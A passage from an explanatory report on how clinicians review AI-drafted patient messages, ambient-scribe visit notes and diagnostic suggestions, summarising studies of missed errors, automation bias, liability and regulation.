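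Direct editing was also faster than writing from scratch, averaging 28 seconds per answer instead of 52. But the drafts that doctors changed took 50 seconds each. Nearly all the time saved came from the 110 drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. That is enough time to read 60 words once, but not to look anything up. A hospital that buys the feature to save time is relying on its clinicians to leave most drafts unchanged.

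### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested what happens when such a draft is dangerous. Their experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, involved 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician reviewed AI drafts for 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

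| Error in the draft | What the physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled medication name | Careful reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Attention to the symptoms in the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach virus | Attention to the symptoms, and a second possible diagnosis |

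Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for an infection. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error, and at least 13 missed each of the other three. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician caught all four.

The drafts in the blood clot and ketoacidosis cases contained errors of omission, because each left out a warning the patient needed. At Purolea, the drug maker whose AI agents never mentioned process validation, someone had to know the regulations to notice the omission. In these two cases the clues were in the patients' messages, yet most physicians missed them. A fluent answer about stomach viruses may have kept them from considering another diagnosis.

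Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or at most nine people, sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in place. An edit recorded in a hospital's logs is therefore not evidence that the reply was correct, since the physician may only have added a friendly closing line. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took the Dutch adoption and editing figures to imply safe use, but they did not measure whether the sent replies were correct.

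Of the 20 physicians, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were good, and Biro and colleagues suggest that these may have made the physicians less vigilant.

Five of the 20 physicians (25%) detected the ketoacidosis error, but with so few participants, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The four errors tested also can't represent everything a model might get wrong. Physicians may take less care when no real patient is waiting, or more care when researchers are watching. Because all of them worked from drafts, the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply without one. Trials of diagnostic advice are better suited to measuring this.

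The experiment may have been easier than real work in one respect, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation by Shan Chen and colleagues in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for cancer patients risked severe harm or death. If clinicians resemble baggage screeners, who miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, they would catch a smaller share of errors at that rate. The experiment is too small to establish how many errors get through in practice, but it is good evidence that review by a qualified physician can't be relied on to stop them.

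### How low use and missed errors fit together

Low use of AI drafts is weak evidence that clinicians check them carefully. Clinicians reject four drafts out of five but still miss most of the errors in a draft, because deciding whether to use a draft is different from checking it. A clinician choosing between a draft and a blank page can tell at a glance that the draft is too long or answers the wrong question. Once she has chosen the draft, she has to find faults in text that already looks acceptable. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes the same expectation, that obvious flaws would deter clinicians while subtle errors of clinical reasoning might go unnoticed.

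It does limit the damage, because an error in an unused draft never reaches the patient. This protection disappears as drafts improve. In an invented example, clinicians send 10,000 replies and miss two thirds of the errors in the drafts they use:

| | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies begun from a draft | 2,000 (20%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Those drafts with a serious error | 100 (5%) | 120 (2%) |
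| Errors that reach patients | 67 | 80 |

The better model makes fewer than half as many errors per draft, but more errors reach patients because clinicians use its drafts three times as often. It may still be the better choice, because clinicians also make mistakes when they write from scratch, and the Indian study suggests that drafts can prevent some of these. The hospital needs to compare the total number of wrong replies its clinicians send with and without the feature, which can't be worked out from usage figures.

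The obvious remedy for low use is to draft fewer replies. Mandal and colleagues suggest drafting only for messages that are likely to benefit from it, which would also avoid unneeded drafts for messages that require no answer. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time in total. A hospital could therefore start by giving the software reliable access to the appointment system, since a wrong appointment time is also easier to check than a wrong diagnosis.

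In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages. They preferred replies from two models that the hospital managed itself over Epic's drafts, and expected those replies to need less editing. A hospital that switches to such models should expect clinicians to use the drafts more, and should plan for more checking because some clinicians still raised concerns about clinical recommendations.

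Missed errors need different measures. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* describes an automatic checker that uses local context to examine a draft. With this context, the checker found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. But the paper reports that omissions were hard to address, because a clinician has to think of what might matter beyond the patient's question. A separate check of the patient's message for emergency signs could help. If it found vomiting in a child with diabetes, the software would withhold the draft and send the message to a nurse at once.

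The software could also have the doctor answer first. Sharma and colleagues suggest that doctors write their own short answer and have the AI improve the language. The doctor in the nausea case would type "Could you be pregnant?" and the software would turn it into a courteous message. She would still have to check that it had added no medical claims, but she would have formed her own view before reading the AI's message. For questions with standard answers, such as how to prepare for a blood test, a full draft would probably be more useful.

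### Whether patients are told

When a doctor in San Diego began a reply from an AI draft, the software by default added a line at the end stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. The line is a good disclosure of AI use but poor evidence of review, because the software added it before the doctor had read the draft. If she sent the draft unchanged, the statement that she had edited it would be false.

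The line can also overstate the AI's role. If the Dutch hospital had added it to every reply begun from a draft, it would have appeared on the 302 replies that kept almost none of the AI's wording. The sent norovirus reply contains no disclosure as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print it, though the hospital may have informed patients in another way. A more accurate system would compare the draft with the sent text and word the disclosure to match. The comparison could show that the doctor had changed the text, but not that she had checked it.

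Patients often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a reply. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, 392 members of the public identified the writer correctly only about 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In another study, which used invented messages, 1,455 people from a patient advisory committee preferred AI-drafted replies that physicians had lightly edited to replies that physicians had written, whether or not they knew about the AI. They were slightly less satisfied when told about it, and they favoured the shortest disclosure.

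The drop in satisfaction was small and may not be a good reason for a hospital to leave out the disclosure. A patient who knows that software wrote part of a message has a reason to call back if the advice doesn't fit their symptoms. For the parent of a child with ketoacidosis, that call could matter more than a slightly higher satisfaction score.

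## AI-drafted visit notes that become the record when signed

An ambient scribe is software that listens while a clinician and a patient talk, then drafts the clinical note. The note is the chart's account of the whole visit, whereas a drafted message usually answers one question. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that using an ambient scribe differs from dictation, in which the doctor speaks the note and so chooses every sentence. A doctor using an ambient scribe first sees the sentences when the draft appears.

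*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how these notes are usually produced. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript that labels each speaker. A large language model writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes drawing on the patient's chart as well. The clinician reviews the draft, and the approved text goes into the record.

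The share of American clinicians who used AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to a survey cited by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026).

### One signature for dozens of statements

When Osei accepts an impact item, she approves one sentence with its sources beside it. A doctor who signs a scribe's note approves the symptoms, drug doses, allergies, examination, diagnosis and plan all at once. The audit trail shows one signature and one timestamp, whether the doctor checked all forty sentences or only the last two.

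Small error rates add up over a whole note. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If these errors occurred at random, a 40-sentence note would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the share of affected notes should be lower, but the doctor can't know in advance which notes have errors.

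The doctor can't easily reject the draft either. Osei can reject a proposal without harming the file, but every visit needs a note, so the doctor would have to write one herself.

### How often the drafts are wrong

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and produced 7,545 notes with it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' own assessments of 356 drafts. For each error, the physicians rated from 0 to 5 how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

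| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invented content that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Wrong inclusion or misattribution of something said in the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias that might disadvantage a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

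Two thirds of the drafts raised no concerns, and 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common problem, but invented content was about twice as likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts needed a correction to prevent a risk of serious harm.

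The physicians judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours afterwards. The survey therefore counted only the errors they noticed, and probably left out those most likely to be missed in an ordinary review.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against transcripts rather than relying on anyone's memory. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error using the transcript. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the share to 25%; a scribe connected to the chart might have got those details right.

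Some of the errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might therefore withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the reported share of notes with an error depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judge. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard on a sample of the notes, that share ranged from 28% to 97%.

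Notes written by people are an imperfect benchmark too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. AI scribes still seem to do worse than people overall. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), their notes were consistently of lower quality, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

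### What clinicians change before they sign

The hospital at the University of California, Irvine, kept the AI scribes' drafts, so researchers could compare them with the signed notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits from 200 encounters. An edit could fall into several groups. Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% concerned tone or certainty, and 12% terminology.

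One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving an epilepsy drug a usable dose. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to". These edits show that clinicians were reading at least parts of the drafts closely. But every note in the sample contained an edit, so the study can't show how often clinicians sign drafts unedited, and nobody checked whether the signed versions were correct.

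The team then interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Clinicians edited partly for accuracy. One draft had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, and another included a chemotherapy order for someone else because a nurse had come into the room to discuss it. Clinicians also softened diagnoses that the software had stated too firmly, partly to protect themselves legally, and added details that insurers require. Many wanted a shorter note. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how many errors clinicians catch.

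In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of untouched and heavily edited notes over time, because changes could be an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

British general practitioners (GPs) report much the same variation. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. Nearly all notes were corrected by 41% of users, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Users reported the most trouble when several people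 were in the room or the patient had a complicated history.

Despite the corrections, 80% said the scribe saved them time on documentation. Blease and colleagues suggest that editing a structured summary is quicker than writing from scratch. This is plausible, but the survey relies on the GPs' own reports.

### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

Suppose the patient who takes warfarin returns to Dr Mensah about the sore knee and mentions buying ibuprofen at the supermarket. Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding, as naproxen did, so Dr Mensah tells the patient to stop taking it. The scribe's draft says the knee is improving, the patient takes acetaminophen and the warfarin dose is unchanged.

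Every sentence in the draft is true, and nothing in it indicates that the ibuprofen is missing. If the draft had named the wrong drug, Dr Mensah could have checked that statement against her memory. To notice the omission, she has to recall the conversation unprompted and then search the note for each important part of it. This gets harder with every patient she sees before signing.

AI checkers also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether eight checker designs gave the flawed version a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the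 notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

The evidence about people is less clear. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. When a survey asked the Davis physicians directly about omissions, they reported more of them than anything else. Omissions may be hardest to catch when nobody prompts the reader to look for them. Dr Mensah could prompt herself by writing down the three most important facts before she opens the draft, just as Osei could write her own list of impact items first.

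### How a signed error spreads

In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues tested, the clinician wanted a heart tracing (ECG) that reception still had to arrange. The note recorded it as done in the clinic that day. If a doctor signed that note in a real clinic, the error could spread as follows:

1. Nobody books the ECG, because the chart says it has happened.
2. A medical coder, who turns notes into the codes on an insurance claim, bills for it.
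3. A referral letter to a cardiologist repeats it.
4. An AI summary of the chart lists a past ECG with a date.
5. The cardiologist's scribe draws on the chart and puts the ECG in the next note.

By then several documents contain the same error, and a reader could easily mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Correcting the first note would not correct the others.

Billing deserves particular attention because newer tools could assign codes without a human coder, who might have asked where the tracing was. GAO describes these tools and warns that inaccurate notes can lead insurers to pay too much or too little.

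Omissions also affect later care, because clinicians can't act on information that never reached the chart. If Dr Mensah's patient becomes anaemic, the next doctor won't know to ask about ibuprofen. O'Kane and colleagues note that several studies found longer notes after clinics adopted scribes, which could encourage hospitals to summarise charts with AI, and those summaries could leave out more details.

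Doctors were spreading errors by copying and pasting old notes even before AI scribes. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow scribe errors from the visit through later notes, referrals, orders and summaries. Until that research is done, we won't know what share of signed errors stay in one note and what share affect care.

### Checking the draft against the conversation

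Some scribes link each sentence in the draft to the matching passage of the transcript or recording. A doctor who doubts the aspirin allergy can click on it and hear that the answer was inaudible. This should make invented content much quicker to check, but there seems to be no published trial of whether doctors use the links or catch more errors with them. The links can't reveal an omission, because there is no sentence to click. To catch omissions, the software would have to highlight important parts of the transcript that the note does not mention.

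Links also need a stored source to point to. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits independent checks of their accuracy. Deleting them protects patients' privacy, and O'Kane and colleagues report that English health service guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. A clinic could keep the recording until the doctor signs and delete it soon afterwards, but it would then lack the best evidence if someone disputed the note a year later.

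The Irvine scribes divide the draft into sections, such as the history, physical exam and plan, and clinicians choose which to insert. Guo and colleagues' interviews suggest that some use only the sections they consider reliable. This keeps weak sections out of the record, but one signature still covers the finished note. A stricter design would require clinicians to confirm the allergies and medications separately, since Fox and colleagues found the largest group of errors there. If they had to confirm everything, they would probably learn to click through it, as they do with alerts.

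Keeping the original draft costs little and has been useful for research. Guo and colleagues needed it for their analysis of edits. A hospital can also use the draft to see which errors its doctors keep correcting and, after an incident, to establish whether the software or the doctor introduced a statement.

### Orders that wait for their own signature

Several Irvine clinicians wanted the scribe to also draft the orders they mention during a visit. An error in an order can harm a patient sooner than an error in a note. One scribe in Fox and colleagues' tests recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two issued prescriptions. If software sent orders straight from such a note, the patient might collect both.

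It is safer to prepare each order as a draft, for example with FHIR's "draft" status, and hold it until the clinician signs it separately. She then sees two antibiotics in a short list instead of in the middle of a long note. The list can also expose mistakes in the note, because an unsigned ECG order would contradict a sentence saying the test was done. These benefits follow from the design, but none of the scribe studies described here measured them.

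Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers clinician review when deciding whether an AI scribe is a medical device. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarises the conversation for a clinician to review before saving. The same applies to software that arranges information from the visit into medication lists or order sets for the clinician to confirm. A product that saves its own notes, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them without review is a medical device.

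### Who answers for a signed error

The clinician who signs is responsible for the note. Blease and colleagues state that in the UK and Australia, clinicians remain liable for the content of the record whether or not they used a scribe. In American hospitals, a CMS rule requires the author of an entry to verify it. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for the software's errors.

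The MHRA's decision added to that concern. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians also objected, pointing out in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice* that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to appear on the health service's supplier list.

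The MHRA's reasoning is consistent with British device law, which is based on what a manufacturer intends a product to do. A manufacturer does not intend its scribe to invent an allergy, so inventing one does not make the scribe a diagnostic tool. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design against known hazards, such as invented content, before relying on warnings. But the critics have a point about the remaining safeguard, the doctor's review. The doctor has to catch errors in dozens of statements at a time, including errors that can't be seen in the note.

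According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England, which runs the health service there, requires healthcare organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing the scribe's notes. Organisations should also ask how the supplier counted, since the rate can differ several-fold depending on how strict the reviewer is.

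## Experiments in which doctors were given wrong suggestions

Experiments can measure how often a wrong suggestion changes a doctor's mind, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong and can count how many doctors accept them. An audit of signed notes can't measure this, though it can show a hospital how often its software is wrong. The simulated inbox in which physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty message drafts was one such experiment. Researchers have run others on diagnosis, and some have tested ways to help doctors spot bad advice.

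Any such remedy can also affect how doctors respond to good advice. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 right and 100 wrong. Doctors accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. After their hospital sternly warns them about AI errors, they accept 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Before the lecture | After the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50 | 20 |
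| Right suggestions rejected | 90 | 360 |

The lecture prevents 30 errors but leads doctors to reject another 270 good suggestions. It makes them more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A useful remedy would widen the gap between the rates at which they accept good and bad suggestions, which is still 40 points.

### Wrong advice about mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with modern AI advice, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

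| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system did not exist, and the researchers chose its suggestions themselves. Their error rate of 30% was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research. No patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in a real clinic. It also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 80% accuracy may be due to the right suggestions, so the fall to 20% probably overstates the harm done by the wrong ones.

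AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a study of a commercial AI product by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

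These were omission errors, because the readers had no wrong mark to reject. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer pauses on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47, and the pauses were slightly shorter. These changes were small compared with the drop in detection, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

The readers coped better with false alarms. Of the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI had marked three spots with low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers advised AI makers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

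An AI product can mislead radiologists about the cancers it misses and still improve screening overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Experiments with planted errors measure one drawback of AI advice, which a hospital has to weigh against benefits like these.

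### The Lahore trial

A large language model can give a fluent written argument for its diagnosis, unlike a suggested mammogram category, which is a single number. A team based in Lahore tested the effect of such advice on 44 physicians in the summer of 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

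Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

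The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

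The effect on the cases with faulty advice was probably larger than these averages, because both groups received the same sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points. Physicians who did not open a faulty recommendation could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger still.

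Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so it does not show whether the physicians did worse than they would have without it. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 other physicians also worked through six cases, and those without AI had a median score of 74%. If the Lahore physicians would have scored the same without AI, the three good recommendations offset the three bad ones, and the gap between the groups reflects how much the error-free advice helped. If they would have scored 85%, the bad recommendations caused the whole gap. Because the two trials involved different doctors, the 74% figure can't establish how the Lahore physicians would have scored without AI.

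In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A sensible aim is therefore calibrated trust, which means relying on advice from any source to the extent that it is reliable.

The Lahore result doesn't show that AI advice is uniquely dangerous, but a fault in a widely used model can mislead many more doctors than a mistaken colleague can, because it can reach every hospital that has bought the model. To calibrate their trust, doctors also need to know how reliable the software is, which they can't easily learn by seeing one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays,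 it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may not have followed it, since a confusing case can mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated these two explanations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses live. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor saw none of its output.

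The assistant improved the doctors' accuracy. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and with the assistant the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer. The researchers then counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion:

| Assistant's main suggestion | Match when the doctor saw it | Match when the doctor did not |
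|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who never saw the wrong suggestions still matched them 40% of the time, so the 29 matches among doctors who did see them are not all evidence of over-reliance. Matches were about 17 percentage points more common when the suggestions were shown. That difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range after adjustment runs from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more.

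Seeing a right suggestion raised agreement with it by about 18 points, almost the same amount as seeing a wrong one. The doctors gained overall because the assistant was right more often. They accepted more advice of both kinds, the reverse of what happened with the stern lecture, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice hardly changed.

The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, but accuracy fell by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how badly the unaided doctors had done on them. Still, it is plausible that doctors who already have the right answer gain little from advice and may change their answer because of it. The comparison also favoured the assistant in some ways, because the researchers chose difficult cases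 and did not let the unaided doctors look anything up. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its affiliations.

Asking the same person twice is another way to detect the influence of advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI advice two weeks later. The advice improved their estimates overall, but about 7% of the time an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Some of these reversals may have been ordinary variation, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. Earlier studies in other medical fields found such reversals 6% to 11% of the time.

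Researchers often express this kind of influence as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving equal weight to an independent and equally accurate adviser is sensible, because averaging two such estimates reduces error. But if 40% was correct, equal weighting produces an error of 10 points. The experts relied more on the AI when the researchers limited their time. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they made larger errors when they did.

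### Training and experience

Dratsch proposed, among other remedies, teaching users how a system reaches its suggestions and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the mammography experiment. Regulated software already provides a form of accountability by recording the approver's name on the entry. None of these experiments tested whether that makes approvers more careful.

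The physicians in the Lahore trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and they still did worse when given faulty advice. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. Measuring the effect of training would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or faulty advice. If training works, it should reduce the loss from faulty advice without reducing the gain from sound advice. Until someone runs such a trial, a company that relies on an AI course to protect its records can't know how well the course works.

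There is better evidence that clinical experience helps protect doctors from wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

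Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the least affected, though wrong advice still made them far less accurate. Pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Relying less is not automatically better, but these pathologists also had more knowledge to test the advice against.

An organisation can't teach years of experience in a course, but it can restrict who may accept a risky suggestion. A hospital that lets newly qualified doctors accept AI-proposed diagnoses late at night is relying on people who these studies suggest are easily swayed.

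### Explanations

Showing doctors the reasons for a suggestion is the remedy regulators have most clearly adopted. The FDA's fourth criterion for decision-support software requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Whether this helps in practice seems to depend on the form of the explanation and who reads it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

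| Form of advice | Model's first choice correct | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was large enough to rule out chance.

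In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. They followed correct advice somewhat more often with the reasoning, and the model was also more accurate when it produced it. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Step-by-step reasoning seems worth using, but mainly because it improved the model's advice and made correct advice more convincing.

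Radiologists did much worse with the list of five, adopting a wrong first choice most of the time. A list may look complete and discourage people from thinking of anything that isn't on it. An assessor reading a tidy list of impact items could make the same mistake. The result also casts doubt on the idea that offering several options protects a professional's independence.

The figures on wrong advice come from few cases, though. The model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave only a diagnosis and four when it gave its reasoning. These were not all the same cases, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

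Explanations had a less favourable effect in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was correct on about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also read a language model's explanation.

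| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation looks better on average only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the average change with a written explanation is

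13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 10/12 this gives a gain of about 7.7 points, but at *p* = 0.6 the gain disappears. The explanation made people defer more to the AI whether it was right or wrong, so it is a poor way to catch errors. A company that looked only at average accuracy would miss this increase in deference.

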